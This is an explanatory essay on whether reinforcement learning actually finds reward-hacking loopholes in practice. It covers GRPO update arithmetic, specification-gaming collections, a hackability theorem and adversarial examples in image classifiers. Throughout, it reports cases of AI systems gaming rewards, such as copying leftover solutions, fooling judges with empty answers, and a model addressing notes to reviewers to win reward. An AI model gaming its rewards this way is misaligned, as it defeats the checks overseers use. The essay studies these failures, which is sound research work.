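# From exploit existence to exploit prevalence under ordinary training

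## What it means for an exploit to exist and for training to find it

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system tries something, a scoring rule gives the result a number called the reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models use it for mathematics, programming and work with software tools. The scoring rule seldom captures everything its designers care about. Behaviour that collects reward without doing the task is called reward hacking. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes from researchers, traces reward hacking to two kinds of flaw: a reward that measures the wrong thing, and an environment whose intended limits the system can break.

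People who look for exploits usually find some, but routine training does not always lead models to use them. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes an early training run in which language-model agents worked on programming tasks whose files still held copies of the correct code, in build folders, archives and package caches. Agents copied this code in 12.33% of all attempts at one family of tasks. For *Investigating reward hacking*, the non-profit research group EleutherAI wrote 26 kinds of exploit into about 750 coding problems, built a checking program that would accept each kind, and left hints in the problem descriptions. Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters still learned to use the exploits "very slowly, if at all" through many variations of training, unless the prompt told them to look.

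### Terms and units

A loophole is a flaw in a reward, judge, opponent or environment that rewards behaviour its designers did not want. An exploit is a behaviour that gains from a loophole. The leftover code in the build folder is a loophole, and copying it is an exploit. An existence proof is a demonstration, by hand or by any search, that an exploit works. Routine training is training run for its normal purpose, with no step added to make the exploit appear. A dedicated adversary is a search or agent whose only purpose is to find weaknesses in a given target.

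It is easy to group exploits that are only known to exist with exploits that routine training has found. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) used 80 of the company's real training environments in an experiment on the effects of cheating. These included environments where a model had hacked the reward during a real run and others where reviewers had found that a model could. The mixture suited that experiment, but only the environments hacked in a real run are evidence of what training finds.

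Theory also gives reason to expect plentiful existence proofs. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates a 2022 theorem by Skalse and colleagues about pairs of reward functions, the true one and the proxy used in training. A pair is unhackable if no change of behaviour raises the proxy while lowering the true reward. If the available behaviours include a continuous range, then any two unhackable rewards that express some preference must rank all those behaviours identically. A proxy that differs from the true reward in any ranking is therefore open to some exploit. With a finite set of behaviours, under mild conditions, some proxies differ from the true reward and are still unhackable. Because the theorem covers almost every proxy anyone would use, it cannot be used to predict which exploits training will find.

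The prevalence of an exploit, meaning how common it is, can be measured as the share of training runs in which it takes hold, the share of episodes (single attempts at a task) that contain it, or the share of deployed systems that carry it. These measures can differ. An average of 12% over many runs could mean that the exploit appears in about an eighth of the episodes in every run, or in nearly all the episodes of one run in eight. The denominator matters within a single run too: the copied code in *Maco-RL* made up 12.33% of all attempts but 42.84% of the attempts that earned a positive reward. An exploit can also appear in every training run but in no deployed system, if developers catch it each time. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, recommends that reports state the unit of analysis and the number of independent runs, and warns against pooling the rates.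 The share of environments flagged for problems is a different measure. Anthropic flagged over 10% of the environments in its production mix, but that figure counted loopholes together with broken tasks and misconfigurations, and it is not a rate of exploitation.

### How on-policy training reinforces a behaviour

A policy is a model described by the probability it assigns to each possible answer to any prompt. The starting policy is the model when reinforcement learning begins. Training is on-policy when the model learns from answers that its current version produces. The model therefore has to produce a good answer or an exploit itself before training can reinforce it.

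The method behind most of the language-model experiments discussed here is GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, call it the de facto standard for improving reasoning in language models. One training step runs like this. The program draws a batch of prompts, say 32. For each prompt the policy writes a group of answers, say eight, choosing words at random according to its own probabilities, which makes 256 samples. The scoring rule gives each answer a reward, often 1 for accepted and 0 for rejected. The program then compares each answer with the others in its group:

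advantage = (reward of the answer − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

The program adjusts the model's weights to make answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable. Larger advantages in either direction have a stronger effect. Once an answer's probability has moved by a set ratio, commonly around 20%, a clipping rule stops that answer from pushing the change further. The program then discards the samples and generates new ones with the updated policy. An older method, PPO, trains a second network to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, so it often needs many more samples per prompt, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes.

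If one answer in a group of eight earns the reward, its advantage is about 2.5, and the other seven get about −0.35 each. If seven earn it, each of the seven gets about 0.35, a seventh of what the lone success got. If all eight earn it, or none does, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. The calculation is the same whether a rewarded answer solved the problem or fooled the checker. On a problem that the model can hardly ever solve, an accepted exploit may be the only rewarded answer in its group.

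### Four stages between a loophole and a habit

Under this procedure, an exploit has to pass four stages: the policy samples it, it receives reward, it receives more reward than the alternatives, and it persists without being patched or displaced by another behaviour.

An exploit's propensity is the share of a policy's samples that contain it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) measured this for 14 kinds of empty answer that can fool a language model acting as judge, such as a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:". The starting model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, produced one of the 14 kinds in 19 of 174,760 answers to mathematics problems.

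How often an exploit is rewarded depends on the judge. One judge in the same study accepted the lone brace as a correct answer on 63% of problems, while another accepted each of the strings on at most 0.4%. An exploit's exposure is its propensity times its chance of reward, and multiplying exposure by the number of samples per step gives the number of rewarded exploits per step. At these acceptance rates, an exploit that appears in 1% of samples, with 256 samples per step, would be rewarded about 1.6 times per step by the lenient judge and at most about once every hundred steps by the strict one. Even the exploit that a judge accepts most often may have low exposure if the policy almost never writes it.

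Because the advantage compares each answer's reward with the average for its group, an exploit that the judge accepts 30% of the time becomes less likely, on average, in groups where 60% of answers earn the reward, and more likely where 10% do. A forecast therefore has to account for the difficulty of the honest task. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained models on coding problems with a loophole and found that cheating began earlier when the easy problems came first than under many other orders. They suggest this is because the hard problems then bunch together late in training, where correct answers are scarcer and compete less with an exploit the policy has already discovered.

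An exploit can pass all of these tests and still be absent from the finished model. In February 2026 Anthropic noticed that Claude Mythos Preview, then in training, was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and was adding excessive caveats to its answers to collect a reward meant for honesty. The company discarded three days of training, returned to an earlier copy of the model and changed the environments. Such fixes depend on people, and Anthropic also found that human reviewers had dismissed some correctly flagged environments as false alarms. An exploit can also disappear without human intervention. In some of the runs by Lyu and colleagues, one exploit became dominant and then gave way to another that the judge accepted more often.

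### The arithmetic of a first sample

Let p be the propensity and n the number of samples in a run. If the samples are independent and p stays fixed, the chance that none of them contains the exploit is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^n

He and colleagues use the same expression for the chance that at least one of many attempted proofs is correct. The runs by Lyu and colleagues lasted 300 steps of 256 samples, which gives n = 76,800:

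| Propensity p | Expected samples with the exploit | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 7.7 | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.77 | 54% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.077 | 7% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.000077 | under 0.01% |

A run has a 95% chance of containing the exploit when the number of samples, n, is about 3/p. For a run of this length, that means a propensity, p, of about 1 in 25,000. With a thousand times as many samples, a one-in-a-billion exploit would have the same 7% chance of appearing that a one-in-a-million exploit has here. People tend not to know p, and estimates of it can be wrong by many powers of ten.

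Nineteen empty answers in 174,760 is roughly 1 in 9,200, so the formula predicts about eight in 76,800 samples. When Lyu and colleagues trained the model against a judge that accepted two of the strings on more than 60% of problems, the model produced five, and no exploit became prevalent.

### Why one sample is not enough

Five sampled exploits were too few to make the exploit common, because each update is small and the exploit has to be sampled again before the next one. Suppose the exploit starts with probability p. Even if every sampled exploit earned a reward, and each reward raised the exploit's probability by the full 20% that clipping commonly allows, the first would take about 1/p tries, the second 1/(1.2p), the third 1/(1.44p), and so on, for a total of 6/p. That is 60,000 tries if p is 1 in 10,000, which just fits within the run, but 6 million if p is 1 in a million, which would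 take 78 such runs. Real updates can be far weaker. In the experiments by Lyu and colleagues, patterns had collected 234 to 804 rewarded samples before exploitation began.

Rare samples may also get less than their share of reinforcement. He and colleagues trained a model to write formal proofs, with 32 attempts per theorem, and measured how the probability of the correct attempts from the first 800 problems had changed. Training usually raised the probability of correct proofs that were already likely, but almost never that of the least likely ones. The loss function itself does not favour common answers, so they attribute this "rank bias" to the optimiser. Taking several optimisation steps on each batch reduced the bias, as did adding a bonus for unlikely correct proofs. The evidence concerns honest proofs, so extending it to exploits is an inference, but the same update rule applies to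 rewarded exploits and rewarded proofs.

However, p changes during training, because updates on one prompt change the model's behaviour on others. Deng and colleagues model each prompt as having its own probabilities of correct, cheating and other answers. In their account, each batch multiplies the tendencies that training has already produced and also adds to them directly. Because of the additive effect, a reward for cheating on one problem can make cheating more likely on a problem where the policy has never tried it. Improvement in honest problem-solving can have the opposite effect, because it raises the average reward that an exploit has to beat.

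The starting propensity does not determine the onset, the step at which an exploit's rate begins a sustained rise. Deng and colleagues mark the onset at the first step where half of the samples cheat. In their 325 training runs, some starting policies that cheated more at the outset took longer to reach that point. With the starting policy fixed, the onset varied with the learning rate and the order of the problems. More samples per prompt tended to make it earlier, as one would expect if the early obstacle is finding a rare behaviour. The onset also differed between repeated runs of the same recipe. A forecast from p should therefore give a range of possible onsets, and the formula for a first sample applies only early in a run, before the updates have changed p much.

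### Ranking existence proofs

Existence proofs differ in how much of this path they test. Each comes from a search that can do something routine training can't, and the more of the path the search skips as a result, the less the proof supports a forecast about routine training. The ranking below, from weakest support to strongest, is a judgement about typical cases.

People at EleutherAI wrote 26 exploits, and the checkers reward them. That doesn't tell us how often a model would write these exploits unprompted.

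Gradients through the target are almost as rare in routine training. An attacker who has a network's weights can calculate which small change to each pixel of an image most increases the network's error, and use those changes to reach an input that random sampling might never produce. Ordinary reinforcement learning provides a score for each attempt, but not how small changes to that attempt would affect the score.

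Training against a fixed opponent is a subtler advantage in finding exploits. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained adversaries that won over 97% of their games against the Go program KataGo. These adversaries learned by trial and error, as in routine training, but their only goal was to beat a single opponent that never adapted.

A search can find long exploits far more easily if it can return to saved states. Suppose an exploit needs ten stretches of play in a row, and random play gets each stretch right one time in a hundred. Random play from the start of the game has a 1 in 10^20 chance of completing the whole sequence. A search that saves the game after each success needs about a hundred tries per stretch, or a thousand in all. *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) used saved states on the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge.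 In 51 of the 57 runs that finished the first level, the best-scoring sequence used a bug in the treasure room at the level's end. Reinforcement learning without a bonus for novelty had failed to finish that level in as many as 22 billion frames. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (Mhammedi and Cohan, 2026) used another search that relies on resets and found a previously undocumented reward loop in the same game. Both teams then screened out the bugs, so their final agents' scores don't measure how common those exploits would have become.

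Asking a model for the exploit changes only the prompt, so the result is good evidence of whether the model can exploit but poor evidence of how often it would do so unasked. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), which studies arithmetic puzzles with an editable checker, models whose training prompt named the loophole exploited it almost every time, and almost stopped when that instruction was removed. In EleutherAI's tests, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, after fine-tuning on other exploits, each found about 35% of a new set when asked to look. Without the request, GPT-OSS models still exploited about 25% of cases, while Qwen exploited under 5%.

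Seeding comes closest to routine training. It puts examples of the exploit into the data used before reinforcement learning, by design or by accident, and reinforcement learning then determines whether the exploit takes over. Lyu and colleagues replaced about a quarter of a small fine-tuning set with their 14 strings and then trained as usual. Three of the seeded runs had unseeded counterparts. An exploit took over in all three of those seeded runs and in none of the counterparts. Seeding tests whether an exploit earns reward, whether it outcompetes other behavior, and whether it persists for the length of the run. But seeding supplies the propensity to exploit, so a forecast depends on whether the data developers actually use would produce a similar propensity.

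## Collections of specification gaming and what they leave uncounted

Much of the confidence that training will find exploits comes from published lists of cases where it did. Researchers often call these cases specification gaming. *Specification gaming* (2020), by Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, defines the term as behaviour that meets the literal terms of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at Google DeepMind, keeps a public list, *Specification gaming examples in AI*. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), by Joel Lehman and colleagues, gathers stories from people who work with evolutionary algorithms, which mutate candidate solutions and keep those that score best. Dharna and colleagues published a sequel with 26 anecdotes in 2026. Dario Amodei and colleagues had already treated reward hacking as a general safety problem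 in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016).

### The case for expecting exploits

Dharna and colleagues left out most staged tests of misbehaviour and chose cases that arose during research with other aims. Most of their examples of reward hacking therefore come from routine training or something close to it, which makes them better evidence than exploits written by hand.

The cases also span different methods. In 2002 Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady wave, and got a radio receiver that picked up signals from nearby computers. An image-translation network learned to hide the details of an aerial photograph in faint noise on a map, so that it could rebuild the photograph from the map. Sometimes different methods reach a similar exploit. One evolutionary algorithm had a six-legged robot flip onto its back and move without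 using its feet. Years later, a reinforcement learning method that rewarded variety made a humanoid robot slide on its hips, after researchers removed the rule that ended a trial when the robot fell. Exploits that unrelated methods keep finding are probably easy to reach.

Fixing one exploit often exposes another. In a hide-and-seek game by Baker and colleagues, the hiders first learned to pick up a wall and run away with it across an endless playground. After the researchers enclosed the playground, the agents found several bugs in the physics simulator. Dharna and colleagues conclude that developers should distrust a new reward even after extensive testing. The recorded cases support that advice, but they are much weaker evidence that a particular exploit will appear in a particular run.

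### A boat race and a battle

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Players score by hitting targets along the course and get no direct reward for progress around it. OpenAI assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race. The agent instead found a lagoon where it circled, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet scored on average 20% more than human players.

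This exploit needed no new kind of action. Hitting a target earned points from the start, and a boat that steers at random will sometimes hit one. Turning back towards the same targets and better timing earned more points. OpenAI does not report the order in which the agent learned these steps, but the scoring rule would have rewarded each small improvement. Dharna and colleagues doubt that the agent would have circled forever on a different layout, with the targets elsewhere or without a lagoon.

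One of the new accounts in their collection comes from Jakob Foerster, who worked on the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a benchmark in which a separate learning agent controls each unit in a small battle. The first experiments used no reward shaping, meaning no extra reward for intermediate steps such as damaging an enemy. The reward rose, and the team thought the agents were learning to fight. When the researchers watched the games, they saw the units running out of the area where the agents had control. StarCraft II's built-in computer player then took over the units and fought competently. The team closed the loophole by changing how the boundary worked.

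Again, the exploit was close to what the agents were already doing. Units move from the start of training, and random movement can carry them over a boundary. Winning as intended required several agents to learn precise control and coordination together. Such wins were probably rare early on, so any battle won by the built-in player would have earned far more than the average attempt. When the designers did add a reward for damage, agents learned a different exploit, letting certain enemies regrow their shields and then damaging them again. This was also close to existing behavior, because agents that had learned to attack needed only to delay the kill.

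### How the entries were chosen

An exploit reaches a collection only if a training run produces it, a researcher notices it and thinks it worth reporting, and a collector accepts it. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* is a fact-checked collection of researchers' first-hand accounts of algorithms that subverted their expectations or exposed unknown bugs. Krakovna built *Specification gaming examples in AI* by merging several existing lists, keeping behaviours that were clearly hacks and leaving out solutions that were merely poor. Publicity brought in new submissions, so the list's length partly reflects how much attention it received. Dharna and colleagues took 16 of their 26 accounts directly from the researchers involved and the rest from interviews and publications.

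All these rules exclude runs in which a loophole was present but went unexploited. The collections therefore provide a count of exploits but no denominator for calculating a rate. A list of 26 exploits could look the same whether the training runs had contained 50 loopholes, a rate of 52%, or 50,000, a rate of about 1 in 1,900. CoastRunners belonged to an internal benchmark of racing games, but OpenAI gives no results for the others, and notes that imperfect proxies often work well.

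Checking each story more carefully would help with details, but it would not solve this problem. For example, Dharna and colleagues place CoastRunners in a well-known suite of Atari games, while OpenAI writes that it trained on the game through its own Universe software.

Selection can also hide exploits. The StarCraft team mistook a rising reward for progress until they watched the games. A team that never watched would have had no exploit to report. Researchers may also stop reporting exploits that no longer surprise them. The lists therefore don't show whether the true rate is higher or lower than readers tend to assume.

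Two of the accounts include a comparison with training that missed the exploit. Klissarov and colleagues trained an agent to find a character called the Oracle, several levels down in the dungeon game NetHack. It succeeded in 40% of attempts, but by staying on the first level and eating a yellow mold, which causes hallucinations. Every monster then changed its appearance at random, and the reward check accepted any neighbouring monster that looked like the Oracle. Earlier algorithms trained in the same environment had not found this exploit. The researchers suspect that their agent explored more deeply because it also received rewards based on a language model's assessments of progress.

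The other comparison comes from Minecraft, where OpenAI's agents could click on an item in the recipe book and close the inventory at the right moment to collect the reward for the item without crafting it. An agent that started from a model of general human play learned to do this, but one that started from a model of the first few minutes of play did not. In both games, researchers know about the loophole only because an agent used it in one of the runs.

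### Why almost every proxy is hackable

Theory might seem to supply the missing denominator, since it implies that almost every reward has a loophole. The theorem described earlier comes from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. Let J₁(π) be the average total reward that a policy π earns under the true reward, and J₂(π) the same quantity under the proxy. The pair of rewards is hackable, over a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

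J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

The true reward then favours π′, while the proxy favours π.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a cleaning robot. The true reward is 1 for each room cleaned among the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen. A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen. Suppose each plan either includes a room or leaves it out. Then a proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because it never ranks two plans in the opposite order to the true reward.

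That changes if the robot can act at random. Suppose one robot cleans only the attic, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times in ten. The first earns 1 from both the proxy and the true reward. The second earns 0.9 from the proxy and 1.9 from the true reward, so the first robot scores higher on the proxy despite earning less true reward.

The general argument is similar. Suppose a true reward and a proxy are an unhackable pair, and neither gives every policy the same score. Then some policy is best under both rewards and another is worst under both. Mixing these two policies in different proportions gives a scale from worst to best. Any other policy scores the same as one mixture under the true reward and one mixture under the proxy. If those mixtures differ, the mixture halfway between them scores higher than the policy under one reward and lower under the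 other, which would make the pair hackable. The two mixtures must therefore be the same for every policy, so both rewards rank all policies identically.

This version of the proof covers policies that can pick one plan at the start and stick to it. Skalse and colleagues extend the result to policies that choose each action from the current state alone. The result also holds when we consider only policies that score close to the maximum, or only those that are almost deterministic. The problem therefore remains even if we consider only the policies a good learning algorithm would produce.

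But the theorem contains no starting policy, no update rule and no probability of moving from one policy to another. Skalse and colleagues state that they make no assumptions about the path training takes, and write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition even counts behaviours with a low proxy reward and a high true reward, which training on the proxy is unlikely to reach. Their example is an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. They suggest that future work should weight hackability by the probability that training encounters the relevant policies, which is much closer to what forecasting requires. They also conclude that developers cannot safely optimise learned rewards, but this follows only if safety requires a guarantee.

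### Whether exploration reaches the exploit

Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* gives a reason to think that training will miss some rewarded acts. Turner argues that reward reinforces the computations that led to it, so an agent that never performs an act never receives reward for it. Some theorems show that reinforcement learning converges on the best possible policy, but they rely on exploration that no real agent could carry out, since an agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself. Turner gives the example of a drug that a person would find extremely rewarding. An algorithm that works out the value of every possible state would eventually send that person across the world to take the drug, but someone who learns from experience can avoid ever trying it.

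Turner was mainly concerned with agents that pursue the reward signal itself, for instance by seizing the button a trainer presses to give reward. Circling a lagoon for points is a different behaviour, and the essay's claims about what agents come to value do not show whether an agent will do it. The point about exploration applies to both.

The essay considers the objection that an agent might press the button by accident early in training and then learn to press it again. Turner answers that developers should keep the button away from the agent until the agent can predict the effects of pressing it. That precaution requires developers to know where the button is. In CoastRunners and the StarCraft benchmark, the developers did not know about the loopholes, and agents found them through ordinary exploration.

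*When is reward ever the optimization target* (2024) recounts an objection by the pseudonymous writer gwern that many reinforcement learning algorithms do have reward as their target. An algorithm that plans with a model of its environment can choose an action because the model predicts a reward, even if the agent has never tried that action. In 2023 Turner added a note limiting *Reward is not the optimization target* to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly from sampled rewards. PPO is one of these and GRPO is a close relative, so gwern's objection applies less to the language-model training described earlier.

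Pretraining is a bigger problem for the argument. A language model has read about tests, graders and cheating before reinforcement learning begins, so it may try an exploit that an untrained agent would find only by luck. *Reward is not the optimization target* did not analyse the effect of pretraining. Turner has since accepted that language models begin reinforcement learning with a concept of reward, which makes reward-seeking easier to reinforce than the essay assumed.

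Learning legitimate skills can also make an agent more likely to find an exploit. In the hide-and-seek game, seekers learned to move a box to a ramp that the hiders had locked, climb onto the box and ride it to the hiders' shelter. The simulator allowed this because agents could push themselves along even when they were not touching the ground. Random play would almost never produce the whole sequence, but by then the agents had learned to move boxes and use ramps, so the exploit was close to what they already did.

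### Nine flawed rewards

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) provided an early denominator by reporting the outcome for every flawed reward they wrote. They wrote nine, across four simulated environments, and trained agents on each. Some rewards gave the right goals the wrong weights. Others measured a goal incorrectly, such as by using average speed instead of commuting time, or measured it in only part of the environment. The main experiments varied the size of the agents' neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the environment.

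| Environment | Flawed rewards | True reward fell as models grew |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | 4 | 3 |
| COVID-19 policy | 2 | 1 |
| Blood glucose control | 1 | 1 |
| Riverraid, an Atari game | 2 | 0 |

The true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those it dropped sharply once the model passed a certain size. In one case, cars were joining a motorway, the proxy was average speed, and the true objective included commuting time. Smaller models let the cars they controlled merge, which slowed the traffic slightly. Larger models stopped those cars on the ramp. Average speed rose because the many cars already on the motorway kept moving fast, but the average commute became much longer because the passengers on the ramp were stuck.

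Other kinds of capability had similar effects. In the traffic simulator, agents with finer control over acceleration earned about the same proxy reward but less true reward. In the COVID-19 simulator, better information about infections slightly lowered the true reward. But greater capability sometimes helped. In one Riverraid setup, the proxy rewarded agents for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger models flew better and survived longer, which raised both the proxy and the true reward.

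The correlation between proxy and true reward only partly predicted reward hacking. Pan and colleagues found hacking in several cases where the correlation was positive, though not where it was very high. The correlation was also lower for trained models than for models early in training, so measuring it at the start of a run could underestimate the risk.

The researchers wrote these rewards to study reward hacking, so the nine are not a sample of the rewards that developers normally use, and five out of nine is not a general rate of exploitation. Even if the nine were a random sample, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 21% to 86%.

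Some of the classifications are also debatable. In the glucose environment, the proxy was the patient's health risk and the true reward was the cost of treatment, so a healthier but more expensive treatment counted as a failure. The table lists one Riverraid reward as harmless because larger models did not lower the true reward, but training for longer on a reward with the same flaw lowered it. Some Riverraid agents also exploited an unplanned bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level while the game continued, which let them survive without shooting.

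In *Correlated Proxies* (2024), Laidlaw and colleagues propose a different test for reward hacking, which compares a trained policy with a base policy, such as typical human driving in the same traffic simulator. Hacking occurs if the proxy correlates with the true reward under the base policy, but training on the proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues. The test could also give a different count from the one in the table, because a large model can do worse than a small one and still do better than human drivers. Researchers can apply it to any finished run if they can measure the true reward. But whether a proxy is hackable in this sense still depends on its optimal policy, which training may never reach.

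Later studies of language models have larger denominators, such as the 325 training runs by Deng and colleagues and the 26 kinds of exploit written by EleutherAI. The researchers planted the loopholes in those experiments, so the results do not show how many loopholes an ordinary training environment contains.

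## Adversarial examples in image classifiers

An image classifier is a network that chooses a label for a picture. Training adjusts its weights to reduce its errors on labelled pictures. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier mislabels it. Collections of specification gaming list exploits without the total number of cases they came from, but with classifiers researchers can measure both how close the nearest error is to a given image and how often random changes to that image cause an error.

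### Searching with gradients

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers. As noted earlier, an attacker with the network's weights can calculate how changing each number would affect the network's error. Together, these effects make up the gradient. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, used this to look for the smallest change r that makes a classifier f give an image x a chosen wrong label l:

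minimise the length of r, subject to f(x + r) = l, with every number in x + r between 0 and 1

The exact answer is hard to compute, so the researchers followed the gradient step by step to minimise a sum of two terms. One term grows with the size of the change r, and the other shrinks as the network becomes more confident in the wrong label. The researchers adjusted the balance between the terms to keep r small.

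The search found an adversarial example for every image tested, in every network. In one set of examples, AlexNet, a leading network of the time, labelled all the altered photographs as ostriches. On handwritten digits, the search reduced the accuracy of two small networks to zero with typical changes of about 0.06 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, while random noise of 0.1 per pixel left their accuracy at 100%. Some altered images also fooled networks other than the one attacked, at rates from 2% to 87% among six digit classifiers.

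*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued that adversarial examples arise mainly because networks behave in a largely linear way. If a network's output is roughly a weighted sum of its inputs, an attacker can push each of the image's 150,528 values slightly in the harmful direction, and the effects add up. Random noise pushes about half of the values the other way, so most of the effects cancel.

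### Close to every image, yet rarely sampled

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples are so improbable that a test set almost never contains one, yet so densely spread that one lies near virtually every test image. They compared these examples to the rational numbers, which lie arbitrarily close to every real number even though a number drawn at random from an interval has zero probability of being rational. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) objects that the analogy does not explain why training would produce such a strange classifier.

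A much simpler shape has nearly the same effect. Suppose a flat boundary lies at distance d from an image and the classifier is wrong about everything beyond it. The errors then fill a half-space. Now add random noise to the image, drawing each number's change from a normal distribution with standard deviation s. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters, and that part also follows a normal distribution with standard deviation s, however many numbers the image has. The noise therefore crosses the boundary with probability m = Φ(−d/s), where Φ(t) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below t. Solving for the distance gives

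d = −s × Φ⁻¹(m)

If noise causes an error 1% of the time, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, and the nearest error is 2.33s away. The noise itself is much longer because it changes every number at once. Its typical length is s times the square root of 150,528, or about 388s, which is about 167 times the distance to the nearest error.

| Chance that noise hits an error (m) | Distance to the nearest error |
|---|---|
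| 1 in 100 | 2.3s |
| 1 in 1 million | 4.8s |
| 1 in 1 billion | 6.0s |
| 1 in 10^20 | 9.3s |

Errors are ten million times rarer in the third row than in the first, so random sampling needs ten million times as many tries to find one. But the nearest error is less than three times as far away, which makes little difference to a search that follows the gradient straight to it. How quickly a gradient search finds an adversarial example is therefore almost no guide to how often random sampling would find one.

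### How well the half-space fits

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) tested the formula in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, using networks trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes). For each test image, they measured how much noise produced a 1% error rate, then ran a gradient search for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to that error was close to the formula's prediction. In one example, noise with s = 0.08 made a network mistake a panda for a miniature poodle 0.1% of the time. The formula predicts that the nearest such error is at a distance of 0.246, and the search found one at 0.189. A typical noisy copy of the picture is at a distance of about 31.

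The fit isn't perfect. When the search allowed any wrong label for the same panda, it found an error at 0.024, a tenth of the distance predicted for poodle. The formula failed in the other direction for a CIFAR-10 network that had undergone adversarial training, in which the network learns to correctly label adversarial examples generated throughout training. Its nearest known errors were farther away than its performance in noise implied. On handwritten digits, a network trained the same way resisted small changes but was less accurate than an ordinary network in heavy noise (78% against 97%). It had apparently learned to round each pixel towards black or white, which removes small changes but doesn't help it recognise noisy digits.

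The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality makes no assumption about the shape of the errors. If noise hits an error with probability m, and m is below one half, then at least half of the noisy images lie within −s × Φ⁻¹(m) of an error. No shape puts the errors farther away than a half-space does. The theorem applies to the noisy images and doesn't guarantee that the clean original is this close to an error.

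*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) studied a task simple enough to analyse exactly. Points lie on one of two spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and the network has to classify each point by its sphere. After training on 50 million points, a network made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. A gradient search restricted to the spheres still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

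For a simpler network, the researchers could estimate the error rate from the weights. One version had an error rate of about 1 in 10^20 but still had adversarial examples. Testing 20 million random points would have had about a 1 in 5 trillion chance of finding an error, by the formula for a first sample given earlier.

Gilmer and colleagues proved that any model that gets a small fixed share of points on the spheres wrong must have errors close to most points. Real images are less constrained. For handwritten digits, they constructed an artificial set of errors that covered 1% of images and was 6.59 away on average. An ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate had errors only 1.3 away, so training had left them much closer than the geometry required. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, also treats the sphere result as a warning that probably doesn't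 explain adversarial examples in real images by itself.

### Two kinds of prevalence

Ordinary training on natural images almost always produces a classifier that mislabels some inputs very close to ones it labels correctly, though these errors can be extremely rare among all inputs. A successful gradient search therefore supports the claim that training produces vulnerable classifiers, but the claim that users will run into adversarial examples needs different evidence.

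Ordinary processing can sometimes cause errors too. Ford and colleagues tested an ImageNet network on very noisy photographs, and its accuracy fell from 57% to 10% after JPEG compression, though a person would struggle to see the difference. The network had trained on noise, but compression changed the noise slightly. Because the images were already heavily degraded, this result doesn't give a failure rate for normal photographs.

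The rarity of errors also offers little protection against a search that gets partial feedback. An attacker who can't calculate gradients but can see how confident the classifier is can add noise a tenth as strong as s, keep the change if confidence in the right label falls, discard it otherwise, and repeat. If the boundary is flat, each try moves the image about 0.04s closer to it on average, so reaching an error 6.0s away takes about 150 tries, compared with about a billion for random sampling at strength s. The misclassified image would be almost as noisy as a single random sample, so the change would be visible.

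In reinforcement learning, graded rewards such as the points in CoastRunners provide the same kind of feedback, while a pass/fail reward provides none until the first success. The amount of feedback also matters for adversaries trained against a Go program and for strings that fool learned judges.

### Brittle features that ordinary training learns

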